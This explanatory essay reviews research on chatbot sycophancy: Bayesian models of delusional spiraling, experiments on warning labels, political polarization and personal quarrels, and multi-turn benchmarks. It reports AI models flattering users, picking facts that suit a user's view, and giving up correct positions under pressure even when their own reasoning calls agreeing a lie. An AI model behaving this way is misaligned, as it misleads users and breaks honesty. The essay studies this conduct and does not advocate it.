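Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a rational person learns from evidence. She starts with a probability that a belief is true. For each piece of evidence, she estimates how many times more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false, and multiplies her odds by that ratio. If she starts at 50%, her odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

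Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is taking credit for her work. She keeps raising this suspicion with a chatbot, which agrees every time. She thinks an honest chatbot would agree with probability 0.6 if the suspicion were true and 0.4 if it were false, so each agreement multiplies her odds by 1.5. After ten agreements, her odds are about 58 to 1 that the suspicion is true.

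If she assumes that half the replies are automatic agreement, she expects the chatbot to agree 80% of the time if she is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 70% of the time if she is wrong. The ratio falls to about 1.14. If she knows that every reply is automatic, she learns nothing from agreement.

| What she assumes about the replies | Ratio per reply | Belief after 5 replies | Belief after 10 replies |
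|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 1.5 | 88% | 98% |
| Half are automatic | 1.14 | 66% | 79% |
| All are automatic | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The replies are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from what she believes about the chatbot. She should discount only agreement, because an automatic reply never contradicts her, so any contradiction must be honest and keeps its full weight. Suppose she is wrong about her colleague and half the replies are automatic. On average, seven out of ten replies will agree with her and three will disagree. With that split, she ends up 84% sure of her false belief if she takes every reply at face value, but only 43% sure if she discounts agreement correctly.

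The calculation also treats each reply as separate evidence. If the chatbot formed its view from her first message and then only repeated it, ten replies give her no more evidence than one, and her confidence should stop at 60%.

### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added a feedback loop to this kind of reasoning. Their simulated user tries to work out whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% probability. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

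1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and towards the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
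4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot is not designed to convince her of either answer, and if she changes her mind, its sycophantic replies support her new answer. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as growth in her belief in the falsehood over the conversation, and call it catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Since each reply changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, reaching 99% takes twelve more replies in favour of the falsehood than in favour of the truth.

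They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. These spirals were significantly more common at every rate above zero, even 0.1, and at a rate of 1 they happened in half the conversations. In the other half, users became sure of the truth, but with no better grounds, because the chatbot had told them nothing about vaccines. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found catastrophic spirals in 44.5% of conversations at a rate of 0.8.

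At a rate of 0.8, the next reply to an undecided user favours the falsehood with probability 0.48 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4). One such reply makes her 60% sure of the falsehood and raises the probability that the next reply favours it to 0.56. The tipping point at this rate is 52.5%, above which further replies tend to make her surer of the falsehood. When the rate is below about one in six, there is no tipping point, because even a user who is certain of the falsehood is more likely to get a reply against it than for it. A spiral then requires an unlucky run of replies that favour the falsehood.

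Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made things up just as often, but at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every rate of fabrication above zero. The two chatbots differ only in whether the user's words affect what they make up, so the comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop.

Real chatbots are harder to place on this scale. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval's finding of sycophancy rates between 50% and 70% across leading models in 2025. But SycEval measures how often chatbots back down when a user objects, which is different from choosing the most flattering evidence in every reply, so the figure could be much too high or too low.

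### A chatbot that tells only the truth

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In this version of the model, the chatbot must report one of its two facts accurately, but when it replies sycophantically, it still picks the one that suits the user better. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a chatbot that looks up documents and cites its sources but was still trained to win users' approval.

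Spirals became less common, because the chatbot cannot always find a fact that supports the user. At least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time when she says that vaccines are dangerous, and 84% of the time when she says they are safe. So even if every reply is sycophantic, she must already be about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous before the replies favour that falsehood more often than not. But the rate of catastrophic spirals still rose with sycophancy, and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at a sycophancy level of 0.1. The user goes wrong because she treats facts the chatbot has selected as if they were random.

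The protection also depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, at least one would favour the falsehood 99.4% of the time, so the chatbot would rarely need to invent anything. Real chatbots have far more than ten facts on a subject like vaccines, so this remedy probably works less well in practice than in the model.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn the user. In the model, the warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often this chatbot picks them that way. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely and revises her estimate as the conversation goes on.

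If the chatbot flatters the user nearly all the time, she notices that its claims follow her opinions and stops trusting it. Her belief then stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but doesn't learn the truth. A chatbot that flatters her less often is harder to detect, because an honest chatbot would also agree with her whenever the facts were on her side. She can then mistake a run of flattering replies for information. At flattery rates from 0.1 to 0.5, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, but they declined from 0.6 upwards.

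These differences are small. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the axis on the chart for warned users ends at 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned users. In Konigsberg's simulations, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at each rate he tested. He ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, so he could have missed small differences between rates.

The numbers are so low because probability theory limits how often a user with a correct picture of her source can be misled. If she starts at 50% and the belief in question is false, she will become 99% sure of it in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This holds however the chatbot picks its replies. The unwarned user can do so much worse because her arithmetic is ideal but her picture of the chatbot is wrong. The title's claim about ideal Bayesians is therefore true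 of both users, but only the unwarned one faces a large risk. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who observed that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals. When a warned user talked to a chatbot limited to true statements, catastrophic spirals were still significantly above the baseline at flattery rates of 0.2 and higher. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it consists of selected facts.

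Konigsberg argues that warnings also fail to protect the people whom users talk to afterwards. He added to his model a friend who hears ten reports from the user and takes them as honest. Compared with a user of an impartial chatbot, an unwarned user of a fully sycophantic one left the friend 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth, and a warned user left the friend 9.8 points less confident. Konigsberg says this is because a warned user's beliefs sound moderate and so don't arouse suspicion, but the friend in his model never discounts what anyone says. A simpler explanation is that the warned user has learned nothing and so has nothing useful to pass on, which Konigsberg's measure counts as contagion.

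Real warnings are much vaguer than the one in the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label during the eight-turn chat, and the others saw one of three banners above it. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and had no detectable effect. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. These two fuller warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends.

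Such warnings may still be useful despite this result. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the confidence intervals for the two fuller warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's sense of being in the right. The participants also had only eight exchanges to work out how flattering the chatbot was, while the simulated user had a hundred. Still, they trusted the chatbot less without clearly changing their conclusions, unlike the warned user in the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not change.

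### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also mislead a rational user through its choice of examples. Suppose a user has a hypothesis and asks for relevant data. An unbiased source would draw examples from the world as it is, some of which might not fit the hypothesis, while a sycophantic source draws examples one would expect to see if the hypothesis were true. If the user takes these for unbiased data and applies Bayes' rule, she becomes more confident. But she gets no closer to the right answer however many examples she sees, because they depend on her hypothesis and not on the truth.

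Researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants try to discover a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. In this version, the rule was "even numbers". Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel that her guess is confirmed, although the example fits both rules. She would learn more from 14, 2, 90, because it fits the real rule but not her guess.

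Participants worked with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. One was an unmodified GPT model. Others had instructions to confirm or disconfirm the participant's guess, and another supplied random sets of numbers that satisfied the true rule. The researchers recorded how participants' confidence changed between the first round and the third.

| Feedback | Average change in confidence (points) |
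|---|---|
| Examples that confirmed the guess | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT | +5.4 |
| Examples that disconfirmed the guess | −20.6 |
| Random examples of the true rule | −56.8 |

Only 5.9% of the people who used the unmodified model found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Neither the discovery rate nor the effect on confidence differed significantly between the unmodified model and the one told to confirm guesses.

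This experiment is the closest thing to a human test of a truthful but sycophantic chatbot, because the examples were valid and only their selection was at fault. It also used a default chatbot, unlike most experiments on sycophancy. However, the chatbot may have been following the request rather than flattering the user, since a person who proposes a rule and asks for help may seem to want examples of that rule. The puzzle also had low stakes, participants had no prior attachment to their guesses, and the 5.4-point rise was modest. The main harm was that people missed evidence that would have made them doubt their guesses.

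### New information and other sources

The simulated chatbot reports one fact at a time, and when it is sycophantic, it reports a fact against the user's view only when it can't avoid doing so. Real replies are usually longer and more mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, or about five for every three. Even so, it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average. This makes sense if users had already thought of most of the supporting arguments but not the opposing ones. Real users also seem to discount agreement somewhat, since even a chatbot told to be more sycophantic did not polarize choices compared with no chatbot.

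The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult. Adding an impartial source to the model has the same effect as lowering the sycophancy rate. If she hears one impartial report for every reply from a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the average rate across everything she hears is 0.4, and the tipping point moves from 52.5% to 65%. With five impartial reports for every reply, the tipping point disappears. On this reasoning, the same chatbot could be fairly harmless to someone who also asks other people but dangerous to someone who has stopped doing so.

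Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They describe the user's leaning by H, the logarithm of her odds, so that H is 0 when she is undecided. In the simplest case, with no natural tilt towards either answer and no outside evidence, it changes at the rate

aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback, where a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her fondness for flattery. If either is zero, there is no feedback. The second term is her tendency to return to an undecided state, which grows steeply as she becomes more certain. A small leaning fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it.

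Certainty can grow in this model without ending in delusion. If the feedback is one and a half times the threshold, the user settles at about 84% certainty. At twice the threshold she settles at 90%, and she reaches 99% only if the feedback is nearly eleven times the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues also show that strong, authentic evidence can reverse a locked-in belief, although in their model the chatbot itself retrieves the sources that provide this evidence. They did not estimate a or r from real people, so the model does not show which side of the threshold an ordinary user is on.

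## What one conversation does to a user's views

A single conversation can make people's political opinions slightly more extreme if researchers tell the chatbot to validate them. Default chatbots have generally not had this effect. In an experiment covering thirty kinds of decision, a default chatbot even brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although it was measurably sycophantic. Much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from differences in the chatbots' instructions and in what researchers compared them with.

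### Chatbots told to validate political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked about gun control with the model as released, some with a version told to affirm their perspective, and some with a version told to question it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5, 1,019 people gave their views on abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

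Iyer found that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, as mentioned earlier, while the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The default chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. The changes were small. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, the validating chatbot would move someone at 70 to about 73.

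The validating chatbot took whichever side the user was on, so this study is a closer test of amplification than Fisher and colleagues' experiment, in which the researchers chose the slant in advance.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some chatbots supported or challenged the user's views with facts, and others did so without facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. It therefore seems that praise alone doesn't change people's views, but a one-sided selection of facts can.

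Participants also tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. The unwarned user in Chandra and colleagues' model also mistakes a validating chatbot for an unbiased one.

### Feeling in the right about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on personal disputes. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticized it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

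| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, approving minus critical | Willingness to make amends, approving minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with friendly or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these two ratings. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

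These effects are much larger than the political ones, but they are differences between two opposite treatments. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The approving chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the condemning one may have made them doubt themselves, or both may have happened. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it had no group that talked about something else or had no conversation at all. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

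They do have evidence that the approving chatbot resembled ordinary ones. They gave the conversations from the experiment to unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and had each model write the next reply. Both models endorsed the user's actions about as often as the approving chatbot had. However, each reply continued a conversation that an instructed chatbot had already shaped.

### Forty-nine per cent or 49 points

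Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers. Their main result is that the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than people's. The paper words this as 49% more often, so Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* calls a chatbot "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user's view.

In the preprint, human advisers answering general advice questions endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the replies that took an explicit stance. The models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%, 48 points above the human rate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports the same pattern from the chart in the published paper, with models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

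These percentages leave out replies with no explicit stance, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies and 68.5% of the human ones. When those replies are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of its replies and human advisers did so in 12% of theirs. The two least approving models did so about as rarely as the human advisers.

A separate test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other users said they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The test included no posts where Reddit users had sided with the poster, so it could not measure how often the models blame people Reddit users consider blameless, and a model that was simply bad at judging these disputes would also look sycophantic.

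### Thirty decisions with a default chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, compared talking to a default chatbot with not talking to one. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, and how much tax someone owed. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

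Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions immediately and others after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The default version was instructed to imitate ChatGPT's style. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning.

The default chatbot moved people away from their leanings, although it mostly argued for those leanings. It was also more agreeable than disagreeable in all thirty tasks.

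| | No chat | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The default chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic version, most of this narrowing disappeared, but the gap was still no wider than without a chat. Sycophancy therefore moved people towards their initial leanings, but something else in the conversation had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

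The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high because three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everybody who leans towards an option chooses it, a chat that merely confuses people can only make the two sides more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of how sure people were, the average effect fell to 0.13. They doubt that confusion explains the rest, because the default chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

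Few experts expected the chatbot to moderate people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields how a sycophantic chatbot would affect decisions in these tasks, and 82.3% predicted that it would push people further apart. Most of those who predicted moderation thought that flattery would backfire, which would mean that the more sycophantic version moderated people more, but it moderated them less. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would moderate people and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

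### Chatbots told to strengthen, weaken or oppose a view

Agreement from a chatbot may not easily entrench people's opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, or about something non-political. When the chatbot had instructions to weaken people's views, they became less confident in them, and the effect persisted for up to 21 days. The experiment found no evidence that the chatbot strengthened people's views when instructed to do so.

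This null result is hard to reconcile with the four-point rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. Small groups probably don't explain it, since each would have had more than 600 people if the groups were equal in size, compared with about 270 in the first of their three experiments. The two teams used different models, instructions and topics, and any of these could explain why their results differ.

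*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) provides further evidence that validation does not always entrench people's views. In its first experiment, 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about aid to Ukraine. One version tried to persuade them to choose the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Walter calls the other version neutral, but he told it to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. The validating version did not change the gap between liberals and conservatives. The persuading version narrowed it by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and its participants ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than those who talked to the validating version.

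In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total. GPT-4o-mini argued against the most extreme opinion each participant held on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy or the war in Ukraine, while a control group talked about firefighters.

People chosen for an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Hruschka and Appel's reported averages imply that even the firefighter group moved roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points towards the midpoint, which is 5 points from the most extreme position. Chatbots that argued back moved people about 0.3 points further. This extra shift was clear when the researchers combined the two experiments (d = 0.27 to 0.28, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation), but not in the first one alone.

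A chatbot that argued bluntly had the same effect on people's positions as one that acknowledged their views and asked questions. In the first experiment, however, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them after talking to the chatbot that acknowledged their views than after talking to the blunt one (d = 0.55). Rathje and colleagues similarly found that facts changed people's positions, while validation affected their enjoyment.

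Reading a list of arguments may moderate people's views as much as a conversation does. In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, participants either talked with a chatbot that tried to moderate their views, talked with a person who would earn a dollar for succeeding at this, or read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the people had been given. The three groups did not differ significantly in how extreme their views were afterwards, and the largest drop was among those who read the list. All three drops may be partly due to chance, because Walter had excluded people who started at the midpoint and had no untreated group. But the comparison suggests that the arguments matter more than the chatbot's manner.

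People can also change their minds while defending what they already believe. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for their own view or against it. Most debated a chatbot that defended the opposing position, while the others wrote an essay alone.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43), although only 58 people wrote essays of either kind. They also moved further than people who argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it (d = 0.20). A user who argues for her own view throughout a conversation will therefore not necessarily come to hold it more strongly, if the chatbot argues the other side.

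### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons, together with the earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues on default chatbots and policy proposals.

| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Gun control and three other political issues | More extreme, more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | Political issues | No significant rise in extremity |
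| Rathje and colleagues | Told to disagree | Chat about pets | Political issues | Less extreme, less certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to approve | Chatbot told to condemn | Personal quarrels | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Thirty decisions | Opposite sides closer, people more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | Thirty decisions | No significant change in the gap |
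| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Told to strengthen views | Non-political chat | Housing, immigration, economic policy | No evidence of strengthening |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Told to weaken views | Non-political chat | Housing, immigration, economic policy | Less confident |
| Hruschka and Appel | Told to argue back | Chat about firefighters | User's most extreme issue | Less extreme |
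| Walter | Told to moderate | Chatbot told to validate | Aid to Ukraine | Less extreme |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Default | Chat about travel | Policy proposals | Parties no closer together |

None of these experiments found that a default chatbot made people's positions significantly more extreme than a control group's. The evidence for entrenchment comes from chatbots instructed to take the user's side, and even those did not always produce it.

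The choice of comparison group also affects how large an effect looks. Without the control group that talked about pets, Rathje and colleagues could have reported only that people who talked to validating chatbots ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who talked to disagreeing ones. Nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeing chatbots. A similar or larger share of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may come from their critical chatbot, because it went beyond questioning the user and condemned her behaviour.

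Another reason is that users may already know most of the arguments for their own side. Suppose a conversation raises eight arguments. At the default chatbot's rate, about five support the user's leaning and three oppose it. If she had already thought of four of the supporting arguments but only one of the opposing ones, she learns one new argument for her leaning and two against it.

At the more sycophantic chatbot's rate, about 6.2 considerations favour her leaning and 1.8 oppose it. She learns about 1.2 new reasons on each side, which gives her no cause to change her view. The assumptions about what she already knew are invented to fit the results, but they show how a reply can mostly favour the user's side and still moderate her view. If a chatbot presented only her side's facts, every new reason would make her view more extreme.

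The data partly support this explanation. Across tasks and versions of the chatbot, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement or flattery did. People who made a mistake on the comprehension check, and so perhaps had more to learn, became more moderate than others did (by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant. Conlon and Schwardmann also think a little flattery may make people more open to the other side's arguments.

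The same reasoning suggests why default chatbots had less effect in political conversations. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so a balanced or mildly one-sided summary contains little new to them. By contrast, hardly anybody has considered how to divide a budget between two goods before being asked to in an experiment.

### Where agreement might outweigh information

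When someone asks an ordinary chatbot about an unfamiliar decision and wants to get it right, the chatbot's information probably affects their view more than its flattery does. The default chatbot in the thirty-task experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, so the result is unlikely to depend on the chatbot being unusually frank. The moderating effect also did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. The default chatbot seemed to push people's answers apart in only one task, which asked what they would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054), and one such result among thirty tasks could easily be chance.

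But the moral tasks mostly involved small sums of money or hypothetical policies, and none involved a personal dispute, such as whether the user had treated her sister badly. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it cannot supply the facts that the other person would mention. It can at least suggest that person's perspective, but the approving chatbot in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. A chatbot therefore seems most likely to reinforce the user's view in personal disputes. Testing this would require comparing a default chatbot with no chatbot, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for other decisions.

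Information from a chatbot can also fail to correct a user's view when the request invites only supporting examples, as may have happened in the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Many everyday requests do this, such as asking for help making a case or for more evidence of a pattern. Participants in the thirty-task experiment began by describing a decision and which way they were leaning, and most stood to earn more by choosing well. Someone who wants support before confronting her boss has less reason than they did to look for opposing considerations.

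A conversation may change how certain people are more easily than it changes their views. In the thirty tasks, the default chatbot made people more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on tasks without one. Some of the added certainty was justified on tasks with a correct answer, because accuracy also improved. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further than the default but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

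## How bias builds up within a long conversation

When people debate a chatbot, its position usually shifts more than theirs. The best evidence that users and chatbots influence each other comes from the chat logs of people who became delusional while using chatbots. In those logs, the strongest lasting influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

### Debates in which the chatbot gave ground

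Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group debated a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue against the participant's stated position. A second group debated a personalized version, which also had the participant's demographic details, related opinions and initial argument. A control group read a single statement from the opposing side. Each debate lasted at least ten minutes and included at least five messages from the participant.

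Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the finished conversation and had it give its own rating. These are the average changes on a five-point scale, ignoring direction.

| | Read a statement | Standard chatbot | Personalized chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the person's position | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Change in the chatbot's position | – | 1.19 | 1.48 |
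| Gap between them, before and after | – | 3.46 → 1.71 | 3.54 → 1.65 |

Neither group that debated a chatbot changed position significantly more than the control group. The chatbot's position clearly changed. In 89 of 166 debates, the gap between the person and the chatbot narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did.

Both shifts were larger with personalization, but the differences could be due to chance. The difference was only 0.06 points for people. For the chatbot it was 0.29 points, or about 1.7 standard errors by a rough calculation from the reported averages.

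On average, the chatbot moved towards neutral but did not adopt the user's side, so it wasn't pushing users towards more extreme views. But it no longer offered much opposition. Earlier experiments found that chatbots told to argue back can moderate people's views. That benefit may shrink if the chatbot softens its position after a few messages. Participants noticed the gap between their views and the chatbot's narrowing, but underestimated by how much.

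Jiang and colleagues also used a language model to label every change of stance during the debates. Changes became less frequent on both sides as the conversation went on, with hardly any from the 21st turn. If influence had compounded, they would have become more frequent. However, these were debates with an opponent, and a chatbot that agreed from the start might have had a different effect.

### Current models under pressure

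Newer tests follow chatbots through longer conversations, usually with another language model playing the user. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user hold a mistaken belief and challenge the chatbot for up to 25 turns, adapting each challenge to the chatbot's last reply. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted the chatbot as having collapsed only when it asserted the user's belief as a general truth.

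| Model | False claim: by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include between two and eight questions per model on which the first reply already lacked the correct answer.

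Cumulative figures like these can only rise, so they don't show that a model becomes more likely to collapse as the pressure continues. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of the 100 false claims in the first five turns and on 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five, about a quarter each time. After that it collapsed on 8 of 55, then 5 of 47, then 7 of 42. For all four models, the risk was lower in the last ten turns than in the first ten. The claims on which a model is weakest drop out early, which could hide a rising risk on the others. But even if a model were no weaker at turn 20 than at turn 2, it would still fail more often in a longer conversation because it would have more chances to.

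Among models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analyzed cases where the model gave in to the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, gave in on its twelfth reply to a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Emotional appeals preceded a weakening of the model's position 44.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic.

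*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary situations than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to justify manipulating test data. The study tested eight recent models on 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, each with five user messages and five replies. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic reply ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

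Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of sycophancy failures came after the first reply, and they take this as evidence that sycophancy builds over turns. But 80% would come after the first reply if failures were spread evenly over five replies, so the excess is modest. The simulated users also saved some of their pressure for later messages, which may explain part of the excess.

Instructing Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. However, in a separate set of conversations about users' feelings, the percentage in which it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8% with the same instruction.

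*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined five-turn conversations on questions of opinion, with a user who took a side. It found that in 44.0% of them, the model did not share the user's side at the start but agreed with it by the end. This happened more often when the user asked directly for the model's opinion (51.0%) than when the user debated with it (36.3%). In debates, the models tended to concede the user's points in the first reply, which left less room for them to shift later. A small change over a conversation can therefore mean either that the model kept its position or that it gave in immediately.

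### Four paths of influence

Simulated users cannot show whether a chatbot's growing agreement changes a person. Mehta and colleagues studied this using 390,447 messages between chatbots and nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes and fiction. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion.

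The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones, along four paths. Each path has a strength, β, and a rate of decay, λ. A single delusional message raises the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the nth following message from the influenced party will be delusional by

β × e^(−λn)

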